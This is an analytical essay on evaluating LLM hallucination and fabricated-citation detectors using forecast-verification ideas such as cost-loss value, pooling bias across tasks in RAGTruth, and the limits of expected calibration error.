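The model can still compare tools that give only a yes or no. With *b* for the base rate, *H* for the detection rate and *F* for the false-positive rate, the average cost per reference is

cost = *C*[*bH* + (1 − *b*)*F*] + *Lb*(1 − *H*)

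The first part of the formula is the cost of reviewing the flags, and the second is the harm from the misses. Kim and colleagues discuss this trade-off but do not assign costs to it. The calculations below apply the formula to their published rates and assume that reviewers recognise every flagged fabrication and never mistake a real reference for a fabricated one.

In a set of 10,000 references, 200 of them fabricated, Claude Sonnet would flag 1,761 and miss 17 fabrications, while Gemini would flag 585 and miss 105. The table gives the total cost, counting one review as one unit.

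| Cost of a miss | Review nothing | Review everything | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 reviews | **1,000** | 10,000 | 1,109 | 1,845 |
| 10 reviews | 2,000 | 10,000 | **1,633** | 1,929 |
| 20 reviews | 4,000 | 10,000 | 2,681 | **2,097** |
| 100 reviews | 20,000 | 10,000 | 11,065 | **3,441** |
| 1,000 reviews | 200,000 | **10,000** | 105,385 | 18,561 |

The cheapest of the four options depends on how much a review costs relative to a miss. When a review costs less than about 0.2% of a miss, reviewing every reference is cheapest, because even Sonnet misses too many fabrications. Between about 0.2% and 7.5%, Sonnet is cheapest. It catches 88 more fabrications than Gemini but requires 1,176 more reviews, so about 7.5% of its extra flags are right, and they are worth checking only if a review costs less than 7.5% of a miss. Between 7.5% and 16.3%, Gemini is cheapest.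 Above 16.3%, which is Gemini's precision, its average flag isn't worth checking, and reviewing nothing is cheapest.

### Relative economic value

Meteorologists express these savings as a share of what a perfect forecast would save:

relative value = (cost without the forecast − cost with it) / (cost without the forecast − cost with a perfect forecast)

"Without the forecast" means that the user knows only the base rate and either always acts or never acts, whichever is cheaper. A perfect forecast scores 1. A score below zero means the user would be better off ignoring the forecast.

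| Cost of a miss | Cost-loss ratio | Value of Gemini 2.5 Pro | Value of Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 reviews | 0.20 | −0.14 | −1.06 |
| 10 reviews | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| 20 reviews | 0.05 | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| 50 reviews | 0.02 | 0.43 | 0.76 |
| 100 reviews | 0.01 | −0.11 | 0.67 |

The value of both tools peaks when the cost-loss ratio equals the base rate, here 0.02. At that point, always reviewing and never reviewing cost the same, so the base rate alone doesn't help the conference choose between them. Richardson shows that the peak value is always *H* − *F*, which is Peirce's score. A high Peirce's score therefore guarantees high value only to users whose cost-loss ratio is near the base rate. Sonnet has a score of 0.76, but for a conference that considers a miss only as costly as five reviews, using Sonnet would cost nearly twice as much as reviewing nothing.

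### The base rate changes which tool is cheaper

Two tools cost the same when

*C*/(*L* − *C*) = *b*/(1 − *b*) × (*H*₁ − *H*₂)/(*F*₁ − *F*₂)

For Sonnet and Gemini, the last fraction is 0.440/0.111, or about 4, at any base rate. The crossing point still rises with the base rate because the odds *b*/(1 − *b*) do.

| Base rate | Gemini's precision | Sonnet's precision | Sonnet is cheaper when a review costs less than |
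|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 16% | 10% | 7.5% of a miss |
| 5% | 33% | 23% | 17% of a miss |
| 10% | 51% | 39% | 31% of a miss |
| 30% | 80% | 71% | 63% of a miss |

Kim and colleagues are right that the order by precision stays the same when the base rate changes, since Gemini is ahead in every row, but the order by combined burden of misses and reviews reverses. If a miss is as bad as ten reviews, Gemini's burden at a base rate of 2% is equivalent to 1,633 reviews per 10,000 references, against 1,929 for Sonnet. At 30%, the figures are 17,498 for Gemini and 6,395 for Sonnet. A conference whose base rate is 2% could reasonably choose Gemini for all its submissions and Sonnet for papers that reviewers had already found suspicious.

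The right ratio also depends on who is checking. An author who runs a checker before submitting can look up a flagged reference in a minute or two, but could lose the whole paper by missing a fabrication. The author's cost-loss ratio is therefore very low, and they should prefer a tool that catches nearly everything. Organisers must spread their reviewers over thousands of papers, and disagree about how bad a miss is. ACL holds that a fabricated citation compromises the integrity of the whole document. The NeurIPS board told Goldman that wrong references do not necessarily invalidate a paper's content, since the authors may only have asked a model to format a citation.

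For users for whom a miss would be very harmful, Kim and colleagues recommend either a model with database access or DeepSeek-V3.2. Their own results no longer support choosing DeepSeek. In May 2026 it caught more errors than Claude Sonnet, 91% against 78%. But when they retested Sonnet in September, through the same kind of online service, it caught slightly more than DeepSeek had, with less than a quarter of the false alarms. On those figures, DeepSeek would not be the better choice at any cost-loss ratio. Oddly, Sonnet's large change between the two runs barely affects its comparison with Gemini. For a base rate of 2%, the May rates also put the crossing at 7.5%.

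The wording of the prompt can matter more than the choice of tool. In a test on 150 references, GPT-5.1's false-positive rate fell from 58% to 21% when the researchers shortened the instructions. Encouraging Sonnet to answer "uncertain" when in doubt cut its false-positive rate from 12.1% to 1.5%, but also reduced the share of errors it caught from 91% to 67%. At a 2% base rate, nearly half of its flags would then be correct. But the 1.5% is one false alarm among fewer than 70 real references, so the true rate could easily be several times higher.

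The cost-loss model simplifies the review. If reviewers recognised only 80% of the fabrications they were shown, Sonnet's extra flags would be worth less and the crossing at a 2% base rate would drop from 7.5% to 6%. The model also leaves out the harm of wrongly rejecting an honest author's paper, which ICLR tried to limit with human checks and appeals. Reviewers who have dismissed 20 false alarms in a row may also not look closely at the next flag. *Assessing the real-world economic value of weather forecasts under compounding extremes* extends the weather version of the model with a penalty for users' declining trust after repeated false alarms.

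### Papers newer than the model

All the rates so far come from references to papers published between 2021 and 2023, apart from a few later preprints. New submissions cite a lot of newer work, which may not have been in the models' training data. Kim and colleagues therefore ran a second test with 148 faulty references and 300 real papers from 2024 and 2025.

| Model | False-positive rate, 2021–2023 | False-positive rate, 2024–2025 |
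|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 7.2% | 7.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 12.7% | 12.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.0% | 25.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10.0% | 59.5% |
| GPT-5.1 | 41.1% | 75.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 14.6% | 76.3% |

Most of the models flagged whatever they didn't recognise, which was nearly everything, so their detection rates rose too. The results of the two Claude models, whose training data probably runs latest, hardly changed. These models may be better at marking unfamiliar papers as uncertain, or the papers may have been in their training data, in which case they would produce the same false alarms on next year's. Kim and colleagues couldn't fully separate the two explanations. Recent training data may not be enough, though, since Qwen3-235B, with data up to June 2025, still flagged 81% of the real papers.

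The change also reverses the ranking by precision. On the newer papers, Gemini 2.5 Pro caught 63% of the errors and Sonnet 82%. At a 2% base rate, Gemini's precision is 4.9% and Sonnet's is 12.2%. Sonnet now has more hits and fewer false alarms, so it has the lower expected expense at every cost-loss ratio. The ranking by precision can change when *H* or *F* changes, and here the mix of real references changed, as it did for the constructed detector when more of the correct answers were about obscure subjects.

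Giving the models their training cutoff dates reduced false alarms on recent papers, but mostly because the models then gave no verdict on many references, including faulty ones. A person must still check those references, or they go through unchecked.

### What counts as a fabricated reference

Conferences have not agreed on a definition of a hallucinated reference. According to Kim and colleagues, under the ICML 2026 instructions a reference is hallucinated only if no document exists with a title close to the one cited, so a swapped author list or the wrong conference does not qualify. ICLR also counted references with "egregiously incorrect bibliographic information". Shmatko and colleagues use a still broader definition, which includes references that paraphrase a title, drop or add authors, or guess a first name from an initial, because they say people rarely make such mistakes.

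The definitions give different results even for blatant cases. The first reference on GPTZero's list credits a paper about web-browsing agents to "John Doe and Jane Smith". The names are obviously invented, but a paper with that title exists, so the reference would not count as a hallucination under ICML's rule. Both the figure of 53 papers and the base rate would be lower under that rule.

In four of the benchmark's 14 error types, the reference describes a real paper wrongly, for example by naming the wrong conference or leaving out some authors. These errors make up 27% of the faulty references in the second test set. Kim and colleagues scored 20 versions of the tools on that set under three definitions, using the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is the correlation between flags and labels (1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance).

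| Treatment of real papers cited wrongly | bibtex-updater alone | bibtex-updater followed by Claude Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| Count as hallucinations | 0.74 | 0.94 |
| Left out of the test | 0.85 | 0.94 |
| Count as correct, so flags on them are false alarms | 0.69 | 0.67 |

Under the third definition, 16 of the 20 versions change rank and bibtex-updater on its own moves into first place. The combined tool flags 99% of the real papers that are cited wrongly, while bibtex-updater on its own flags 60%. The combined tool's higher rate helps an author who wants a clean bibliography, but it means more false accusations at a conference looking for invented papers. Since each definition assigns different labels to the same references, organisers need to choose one before they can estimate a base rate, a precision or a cost.

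### The forecaster's dilemma

If an audit finds 100 fabricated references, comparing citation checkers on those 100 alone would lead to choosing the wrong checker. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) describes the same mistake in public judgements of weather, economic and earthquake forecasts. People tend to examine forecasts only after a disaster, and then "always predicting calamity becomes a worthwhile strategy". Whenever a rare event happens, a forecaster who exaggerated its probability will look better than one who stated it honestly.

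Lerch and colleagues use 10,000 simulated observations to show that scoring forecasts only on extreme outcomes can favor the worse forecaster. One forecaster knows everything that can be known in advance about each outcome. Another, the "extremist", adds 2.5 to each of the first one's forecasts. Over all the observations, the first forecaster has a mean squared error of 0.67 and the extremist has 6.96. On only the highest 5% of observations, the extremist has the lower error, 1.61 against 2.12. The effect disappears when outcomes are easy to predict, because the good forecaster then predicts the extremes too.

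Several small models in the citation benchmark behave like the extremist. Qwen3-14B, which researchers can run on their own computers, flagged 98.5% of references, with a median stated confidence of 0.95. The table compares it with a rule that flags every reference. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and detection rate, and the last column is calculated from the published rates.

| Tool | Detection rate | F1 | Peirce's score |
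|---|---|---|---|
| Flag everything | 100% | 0.70 | 0 |
| Qwen3-14B | 99.0% | 0.70 | 0.01 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 91.6% | 0.89 | 0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 47.6% | 0.63 | 0.43 |

Qwen3-14B beats both of the better models when judged only on faulty references. F1, a common measure in machine learning, takes false alarms into account but doesn't fully solve the problem. On a test set where 54% of the references are faulty, flagging everything gives an F1 of 0.70, which is higher than Gemini's. If 2% of references were faulty, Qwen3-14B's flags would be right 2% of the time, the same as picking references at random.

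Kim and colleagues used three language models to label 132 difficult references. The models' majority vote was correct for 97.5% of the 80 fabrications, all of which came from real incidents. The other 52 references were real papers that the benchmark had at first wrongly labelled as fabricated, and the vote was correct for only 33% of them. Those 52 are unusually hard cases, so the 33% does not generalize to ordinary references, but a test on the fabrications alone would not have revealed the weakness.

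Giving fabrications extra weight, instead of dropping the real references altogether, creates a milder version of the same problem. Suppose a score multiplies the squared error by *w* when the reference is fabricated and by 1 when it is real. If the true probability is *q*, the expected penalty is *wq*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*², which is lowest at

*p* = *wq* / (*wq* + 1 − *q*)

With a weight of 10 and a true probability of 2%, stating 17% gives the best expected score. The weighted Brier score is therefore no longer proper. As *w* grows, the best probability to state approaches 100% for any reference with some chance of being fabricated. Lerch and colleagues give the general result for any proper score whose weights depend on the outcome.

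They recommend weighting part of the forecast's range instead. For yes-or-no events, this means weighting the thresholds at which people act. *A User-Focused Approach to Evaluating Probabilistic and Categorical Forecasts* (Loveday, Taggart and Khanarmuei, 2024) gives the example of a city that will cancel its New Year's Eve fireworks if the chance of a thunderstorm exceeds 60%. It plots a forecast's performance at every threshold in a Murphy diagram, so users can find the result for their own threshold. In the cost-loss model, a false alarm costs *C* more than a perfect forecast would, and a miss costs *L* − *C* more. A conference with a threshold of 5% would thus count each miss as 19 false alarms, and would include all the real references in the test. This score is proper, so a tool can't improve it by exaggerating.

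The Brier score gives every threshold between 0 and 1 the same weight, which suits few users when the event is rare. Richardson gives the example of forecasts of more than 20 mm of rain in a day, an event with a base rate of 2%. Their Brier skill score was only 0.06, because the average includes many users with high cost-loss ratios, for whom the forecasts had no value. But users with a ratio near 0.02 got about 60% of the value of a perfect forecast.

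## RAGTruth and pooled test sets: apparent skill from mixing tasks

Many hallucination test sets combine several tasks, and models make errors far more often on some than on others. Meteorologists have the same problem when they pool forecasts from wet and dry places. Hamill and Juras (2006) showed in *Measuring forecast skill* that common scores for pooled forecasts reward a forecaster for knowing the local climate as well as for predicting the weather.

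Hamill and Juras imagine a planet with two islands where nobody can predict the weather, so each forecaster draws a temperature at random from the island's usual range. The event is a daily maximum above zero, which is common on the warm island and rare on the cold one. Neither island's forecasts have any skill, but when they pooled the forecasts, all three scores they tested were positive and rose as the two climates became more different. Suppose the event occurs on 84% of days on the warm island and 16% on the cold one, and each island's forecaster gives that island's percentage as the probability every day. The pooled AUROC is then 0.84 and the Brier skill score, relative to the pooled base rate of 50%, is 0.46.

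The effect is also large for real forecasts. Hamill and Juras scored 25 winters of forecasts for whether more than 5 mm of rain would fall in a day at locations across the United States, using the equitable threat score (Gilbert's ratio, corrected for chance). The score was 0.415 when they put every location into one table, but about 0.28 when they scored six groups of locations with similar rainfall separately and averaged the results.

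Pooling can also give one group too much weight. In another of their examples, the threat score is about zero on one island and 0.53 on the other, but the pooled score is 0.50, well above the two islands' average of 0.27. The event is about eleven times as common on the second island, which therefore supplies over 98% of the hits.

They mainly recommend scoring each group separately and, if a single number is needed, averaging the scores weighted by group size. Another remedy is to keep the pooled Brier score but use the event's frequency in each group as the reference forecast. Forecasts then get no credit for knowing how common the event is in each place, although groups with more uncertain events still count for more. They also advise checking that a forecast with no skill scores zero before trusting the score for any other forecast.

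### Two tasks and a detector that knows only the task

Suppose a test set has 1,000 answers about contracts, of which 50% are hallucinations, and 1,000 about emails, of which 5% are. A detector looks only at the type of document and gives every contract answer a score of 0.50 and every email answer a score of 0.05. It can't tell a hallucination from a correct answer within either task.

| | Contracts | Emails | Pooled |
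|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucinations | 500 | 50 | 550 |
| AUROC | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.78 |
| Brier score | 0.250 | 0.048 | 0.149 |
| Skill against the pooled base rate | n/a | n/a | 0.25 |
| Skill against each task's own base rate | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The pooled AUROC compares each of the 550 hallucinations with each of the 1,450 correct answers, which makes 797,500 pairs. In 475,000 of them, the hallucination is about a contract and the correct answer is about an email, and the detector ranks the pair correctly. In 25,000, the hallucination is about an email and the correct answer is about a contract, and the detector ranks the pair wrongly. The remaining 297,500 pairs are ties within one task. Counting each tie as half gives 623,750 out of 797,500, or 0.78.

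A forecast that always gives the pooled base rate of 27.5% has a Brier score of 0.199, so the detector's score of 0.149 appears to be a 25% improvement. The detector's reliability term is zero, and its resolution of 0.051 comes entirely from separating contracts from emails.

Pooling can also make calibration look better than it is. A detector that gave all 2,000 answers a score of 0.275 would be perfectly calibrated on the pooled set. But the contracts would contain nearly twice as many hallucinations as it predicted, and the emails fewer than a fifth as many.

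### What RAGTruth pools

RAGTruth is a widely used set of responses that language models wrote from supplied documents. Niu, Wu and colleagues (2024) gave each of six models the same 2,965 prompts and paid annotators to mark every unsupported passage in the 17,790 responses. The prompts cover three tasks: answering everyday questions from retrieved passages, summarising news, and "data-to-text" writing, in which the model describes a restaurant or bar from a structured record and customer reviews.

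The models hallucinated in 68.6% of the data-to-text responses, compared with 29.1% of the answers to questions and about 30% of the summaries. Niu and colleagues attribute much of the difference to the models' inconsistent handling of structured data, such as opening times. Part of the difference comes from a labelling rule. When a field such as outdoor seating is empty, some models write that the restaurant has none, and the annotators counted this as a hallucination.

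*ReDeEP* (2024) introduced a detector that reads a model's internals and had some of the best published results on RAGTruth. It looks for answers in which the model pays little attention to the supplied text and relies heavily on knowledge stored in its weights. Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*, noticed that ReDeEP's published scores pooled all three tasks. They scored each task separately and also tested a rule that flags all data-to-text answers and only those. The table gives their AUROCs for answers by three Llama models.

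| | Llama-2 7B | Llama-2 13B | Llama-3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReDeEP, pooled | 0.73 | 0.82 | 0.75 |
| "Is it data-to-text?", pooled | 0.71 | 0.81 | 0.71 |
| ReDeEP, data-to-text | 0.40 | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| ReDeEP, question answering | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.60 |
| ReDeEP, summaries | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.56 |
| ReDeEP, average of the tasks | 0.54 | 0.62 | 0.56 |

The rule does almost as well as ReDeEP without using the answers. It also scores 0.78 on the answers of GPT-4, which hallucinated much less often than the Llama models in every task, so the result isn't due only to error-prone models.

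In the Llama-2 7B test data, 82% of the data-to-text answers were hallucinations, compared with about 34% for each of the other tasks. If every task has the same number of answers, an assumption that reproduces the rule's published score, only 27% of the pairs used to compute the pooled AUROC contain two answers from the same task. ReDeEP correctly ranks about 55% of these same-task pairs and about 80% of the pairs that mix two tasks.

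Dubanowska and colleagues call this a spurious correlation. The label correlates with the type of task, so this is the same effect Hamill and Juras described. Data-to-text corresponds to the warm island in their example. The tasks do differ in hallucination rate, but that difference doesn't help anyone decide which restaurant description is wrong.

A detector like ReDeEP isn't told the task, whereas a forecaster knows which island the forecast is for. But the detector could easily pick up the task from the model's activations. Dubanowska and colleagues trained a linear probe on Llama-2's activations to recognise prompts containing structured data, and it made no mistakes on the test set. This doesn't prove that ReDeEP uses that information. Its scores may run higher on data-to-text answers for some other reason, but the pooled AUROC is inflated either way.

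The separate scores are less precise because they rest on fewer answers. Only about 27 of the data-to-text answers were correct. With so few, a detector with no skill would score between 0.38 and 0.62 in 95% of tests, so the 0.40 for data-to-text doesn't show that the detector is worse than guessing.

Dubanowska and colleagues also compared ReDeEP with simple linear probes within each task. On Llama-2 7B, the probes did better on all three tasks, with AUROCs of 0.69 for question answering, 0.66 for data-to-text and 0.64 for summaries. On Llama-3 8B, they did much better on question answering and slightly worse on the other two. The probes had an advantage because they were trained on RAGTruth's labels, whereas ReDeEP uses labels only to tune its settings.

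### How pooling hides skill

A detector can also look worse on a pooled set than on any of its parts. Suppose a second detector scores contract hallucinations 0.4 and correct contract answers 0.2, but scores email hallucinations 0.8 and correct email answers 0.6. Its AUROC is 1 within each task but 0.40 on the pooled set, because every contract hallucination scores below every correct email answer. Recalibrating separately for each task would raise the pooled AUROC to 1. A single recalibration for both tasks would not help because it can't change the order of the scores.

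In *What do Geometric Hallucination Detection Metrics Actually Measure?*, Yeats, Buckheit and colleagues (2025) found this problem in detectors that measure geometric properties of a model's activations, such as their spread. They gave Llama 3.1 8B correct and incorrect numerical answers to questions about multiplication, the dates of historical events, and how often a word appears in a list. One measure, the hidden score, had an AUROC of 0.88 for small errors in multiplication, 0.66 for history and 0.51 for counting, but only 0.56 on all three together. Its typical value differed more between subjects than between right and wrong answers.

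Their solution compares each answer with altered copies of itself. They change the number by 1, 2 or 5 in either direction, measure the activations again, and calculate how many standard deviations the original lies from the average of the copies. This raised the pooled AUROC of the hidden score to 0.96, and that of an attention-based measure from 0.55 to 0.89.

The gain can't come only from putting the three subjects on a common scale, since 0.96 is higher than the hidden score on any one subject. Comparing an answer with its neighbours evidently adds information, as a correct number stands out from nearby wrong ones. The method is harder to apply outside this test because someone must locate the part of the answer to check and choose sensible alternatives, which is simple for a number but not for a summary. Yeats and colleagues also wrote the errors themselves and reported each result from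 the model's best-performing layer, so the figures are probably optimistic for natural hallucinations.

Pooling can change which detector looks better, because it can add or remove apparent skill. *Estimating Uncertainty of Omnimodal Large Language Models via External Omnimodal Embeddings* (2026) tests models that take sound and images as well as text. Asking one model to rate its own answers gave a pooled AUROC of 0.70, ahead of the study's own method at 0.65. Averaged over the four parts of the test set, both scored 0.66 after rounding, with the study's method very slightly ahead. The model tended to express more confidence on the easier parts, which raises the pooled AUROC.

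### When detectors meet new data

Scoring tasks separately shows how well a detector works on the kinds of data in the test set, but the detector may still fail on other kinds. When Dubanowska and colleagues tuned ReDeEP on RAGTruth and tested it on another collection, Dolly, its AUROC was 0.50, compared with 0.62 when they tuned it on Dolly. Probes trained on RAGTruth scored between about 0.50 and 0.54 on questions from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension set.

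Some of these results may understate how much ranking ability the detectors retained. Several of the classifiers' AUROCs match what one would get from their yes-or-no flags instead of their scores. One classifier, trained on question answering, flagged every data-to-text answer and so has an AUROC of exactly 0.50, regardless of how its scores ordered them. Its threshold may have been wrong for the new task. This doesn't explain the result for ReDeEP on Dolly, which appears to use the full range of scores.

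Failure on new data is a different problem from the one Hamill and Juras described. Differences in base rates between tasks can't distort a score computed on a single new task. When a detector fails there, it has learned a pattern that no longer separates right answers from wrong ones. Both problems can arise when a probe trained on a mixture of tasks does well by learning to recognise the task, which doesn't help it identify wrong answers within a new one.

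In *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, Vaddi and Vaddi (2026) avoided mixing tasks by training each detector on a single subject. They used the activity of individual neurons in five small models to predict errors in six subjects, including law, finance and science. The average AUROC was 0.78 on the subject used for training and 0.56 on the others. They counted any wrong answer as a hallucination, including a wrong moral judgement or a missed security flaw in code, so the detectors were tested on very different kinds of error as well as different subjects.

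Detectors transfer better between similar tasks. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) found that probes trained on one set of factual questions often worked on another, but most pairs of tasks needed quite different probes. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports that a probe trained on one unusual kind of lying had an AUROC of 0.28 on ordinary true and false statements, so it tended to rank them backwards. A probe trained on all the kinds of data together did well on each. That is encouraging for a company that can label examples of everything its users ask about, but it doesn't show that the probe would work on new kinds of data.

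Shortcuts within a task may explain part of the failure. If wrong answers in the training data tend to be longer, for example, a probe can learn to measure length. Bhandari, Harshith M R and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, tried to prevent this by adding the word "True" or "False" after each answer and training the probe to say whether the word fitted. They used equal numbers of all four combinations of right or wrong answer and fitting or unfitting word, so the length of an answer alone does not predict whether the word fits.

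They trained probes on trivia questions and tested them on two other datasets. For the small model Gemma 2, the AUROC of a conventional probe fell from 0.77 on trivia to 0.65 and 0.54. The new probe started slightly lower, at 0.76, but fell only to 0.74 and 0.65. Across three models, it beat the conventional probe in five of six tests on new data. The two probes use activations from different points in the text, so the improvement may not come entirely from removing shortcuts.

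### When the pooled score is the right one

A deployed detector does encounter mixed tasks, and knowing that one task is riskier than another is useful there. Reviewers with time to read half of the 2,000 answers about contracts and emails would find 500 of the 550 hallucinations by reading the ones about contracts, compared with about 275 by choosing at random. The pooled AUROC of 0.78 reflects this benefit, unlike the within-task average of 0.50.

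In slides on the same work, Hamill considers a similar objection, that pooling only redefines the climate and so the pooled score is correct relative to the combined climate of both islands. Hamill and Juras reply that people can calculate the score this way but will draw the wrong conclusions, because location should be one of the predictors.

For a company, the same reasoning means comparing a detector with a rule based on what the company already knows, such as whether a document is a contract. A product with a pooled AUROC of 0.78 on these answers therefore adds nothing to that rule, although it looks much better than chance. On RAGTruth, ReDeEP's advantage over the data-to-text rule is between 0.01 and 0.05. Researchers can report such a baseline with little extra work. *HalluPrism* (2026), which predicts what kind of error a model that reads images will make, includes a baseline based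 only on which dataset and model are involved, and that baseline was already hard to beat.

The right figure depends on how people will use the scores. *When Does an AUROC Comparison Survive a Change in Population Mix?* (Movahhedrad, Hasani Balyani and Mousavi Davoudi, 2026) recommends pooled AUROC when one score ranks outputs from all tasks together, and the average of the per-task AUROCs when people compare outputs only within a task. A newsroom with a single queue of suspicious answers therefore needs the pooled figure, while a law firm whose contract and email teams each check their own answers needs the average.

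A pooled score is also valid only for the mixture of tasks in the test set. If contracts made up 10% of the answers instead of half, the AUROC of the detector that uses only the document type would fall from 0.78 to 0.74. If they made up 1%, it would fall to 0.54. The score changes because the balance of tasks affects the mix of cases within each class, even if nothing changes within either task.

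The best detector can also change with the mixture of tasks. Movahhedrad and colleagues compared 35 methods on a language model's answers to four tasks. In 239 comparisons, one method beat the other on every task, but in 66 of those the losing method scored higher on some mixture of the tasks. For example, a score based on token probabilities beat one based on agreement between samples by at least 0.01 on each task. It led by 0.08 when all four tasks had equal weight but trailed by 0.08 in another mixture.

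Many of the reversals depended on how the researchers marked the answers. Of the 62 reversals they found in one half of the data, only 13 held up in the other half under all three ways of marking. The mixtures also may not resemble any that a company would encounter.

Replacing each score with its rank within its own task removed all 66 reversals. But ranking within tasks loses information about which tasks are riskier, which matters when answers from all tasks go into a single review queue. Recalibrating each task's scores separately keeps that information and puts the tasks on a common scale, provided each task has enough labelled answers.

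## HalluScan: detectors that rank well and detectors that are calibrated

*HalluScan*, from May 2026, is one of the few published comparisons of hallucination detectors that measure both ranking and calibration. Four small open models, of 1.5 to 3 billion parameters, each answered 50 questions from each of three datasets. TruthfulQA contains questions that people often get wrong because of popular misconceptions, Natural Questions contains real Google searches, and ARC-Challenge contains multiple-choice science questions for schoolchildren. An automated comparison with reference answers determined which answers were labeled hallucinations. The models hallucinated in 93% of their answers on TruthfulQA, 74% on Natural Questions and 2.5% on ARC-Challenge, for a total of about 339 hallucinations in 600 answers, or 56.5%.

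| Detector | What the score measures | AUROC | Expected calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-evaluation | The model's own doubts about its claims | 0.688 | 0.390 |
| Self-consistency | Disagreement among five sampled answers | 0.638 | 0.372 |
| Language inference | How weakly the evidence supports the claims | 0.584 | 0.368 |
| Semantic entropy (reversed) | Spread of meanings among five sampled answers | 0.527 | 0.083 |
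| Judge (reversed) | Share of claims that another model finds unsupported | 0.510 | 0.392 |
| Retrieval (reversed) | How weakly retrieved documents support the claims | 0.454 | 0.510 |

Expected calibration error is the average gap between scores and observed frequencies, so lower is better. Semantic entropy has by far the lowest calibration error, but it ranks answers barely better than chance.

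### Scores between 0 and 1

Each method's formula produces a score between 0 and 1, which the study treats as a probability of hallucination, although none of the scores began as one. For semantic entropy, the formula divides the entropy by its highest possible value for five answers, log 5. If four answers agree and one differs, the score is 0.31, regardless of how often such answers are wrong.

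Three detectors tended to score correct answers higher than hallucinations, so the study reversed them by replacing each score *s* with 1 − *s*. The 4-to-1 split then scores 0.69, and five answers that all agree score 1, which would mean certain hallucination if read as a probability. This reversal can greatly change calibration, although *HalluScan* says it has no effect. If 90% of the answers that score 0.9 are hallucinations, that score is perfectly calibrated, but the reversed score of 0.1 is 80 percentage points too low.

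HalluScan attributes the reversal of semantic entropy to small models repeating the same misconception when they are wrong and varying their wording when they are right. The reversed score should then work well on TruthfulQA, which is built from misconceptions, but its AUROC there is 0.45, so the original score would have had 0.55. Differences between the datasets are a more likely cause. They also affect the retrieval detector, whose reversed score has an AUROC of about 0.6 on both TruthfulQA and Natural Questions but 0.454 on the pooled answers.

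The pooled figures are a low standard. A rule that ignores each answer's content and scores it by its dataset's hallucination rate would have a pooled AUROC of 0.91, far above the best detector's 0.688.

### Expected calibration error

To compute expected calibration error (ECE), researchers sort the scores into bins. If bin *k* holds a share *wₖ* of the outputs, with an average score of *pₖ* and an observed frequency of *fₖ*, then

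ECE = Σ *wₖ* |*fₖ* − *pₖ*|

*HalluScan* uses ten bins to compute expected calibration error (ECE). ECE averages the gaps between the detector's scores and the observed frequencies, and the reliability term in Murphy's decomposition averages the squares of those gaps. For the constructed detector with scores of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, ECE is 0.7 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.11 + 0.1 × 0.10 = 0.06.

ECE is easier to read than a reliability term because it is in units of probability, but it is not a proper scoring rule. A detector that always states the base rate has an ECE of zero, as does one that gives every hallucination 1 and every correct answer 0. In small samples, ECE can favour a forecaster who withholds information. Suppose that five answers each have a 20% chance of being hallucinations and five others each have an 80% chance. An honest forecaster states those probabilities and has an expected ECE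 of 0.13, because the observed frequencies in groups of five vary by chance. A forecaster who states 50% for all ten has an expected ECE of 0.10. The Brier score correctly favours the honest forecaster, with an expected score of 0.16 against 0.25.

### What the two detectors know

HalluScan publishes no Brier scores or bin counts, so readers can't calculate the exact reliability and resolution terms from it. But the reliability term, computed with the same bins, must be at least ECE², because an average of squares is never smaller than the square of the average. This lower bound is 0.138 for self-consistency and 0.007 for semantic entropy.

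Estimating resolution requires an assumption, here that the frequency of hallucinations rises evenly from the lowest-scoring answers to the highest. At a base rate of 56.5%, an AUROC of 0.638 then corresponds to a rise of about 41 percentage points and a resolution of 0.014. The results for self-consistency fit this assumption fairly well, with hallucinations making up 36% of the lowest-scoring eighth of answers and 73% of the highest-scoring eighth. For semantic entropy, the same assumption gives a rise of only 8 points and a resolution of about 0.0005.

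| | Self-consistency | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability term | at least 0.138 | at least 0.007 |
| Resolution (estimated) | 0.014 | 0.0005 |
| Skill of the raw scores | −0.5 or worse | −0.03 or worse |
| Skill after perfect recalibration | 0.06 | 0.002 |

Both detectors therefore do worse than always stating 56.5%. Semantic entropy looks calibrated because its scores average close to the base rate, but they add almost no information about individual answers. Self-consistency scores carry some information, but most are too low to be read as probabilities. They lie between 0.05 and 0.20, where 39% to 69% of the answers are hallucinations.

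*HalluScan* recommends semantic entropy for decisions that depend on the size of the risk, because its probabilities "may be more actionable" than those of self-evaluation. That advice is hard to defend, because a user who assumed the average hallucination rate would make nearly the same decisions, and that average is not representative of any of the three datasets.

### How bins change the answer

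ECE also depends on the choice of bins. Take eight answers, four of them hallucinations:

| Score | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination? | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

With two equal-width bins, the lower four answers have an average score of 0.25 and include one hallucination, while the upper four have an average of 0.75 and include three, so ECE is zero. It rises to 0.10 with three bins, 0.25 with four, and 0.375 with ten, which put each answer in its own bin. One cause, as *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) explains, is that errors in opposite directions can cancel out within a bin. Narrow bins avoid this but hold few answers, so chance creates gaps between average score and hallucination rate even for a perfectly calibrated detector.

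The problem also appears in larger examples. Dimitriadis and colleagues plotted 86 rain forecasts for Niamey in Niger using 9, 10 and then 11 bins, and got three very different reliability diagrams. In a later paper, Dimitriadis and colleagues quote a review's warning that the choice of bins "enables the analyst to fudge results", whether on purpose or not.

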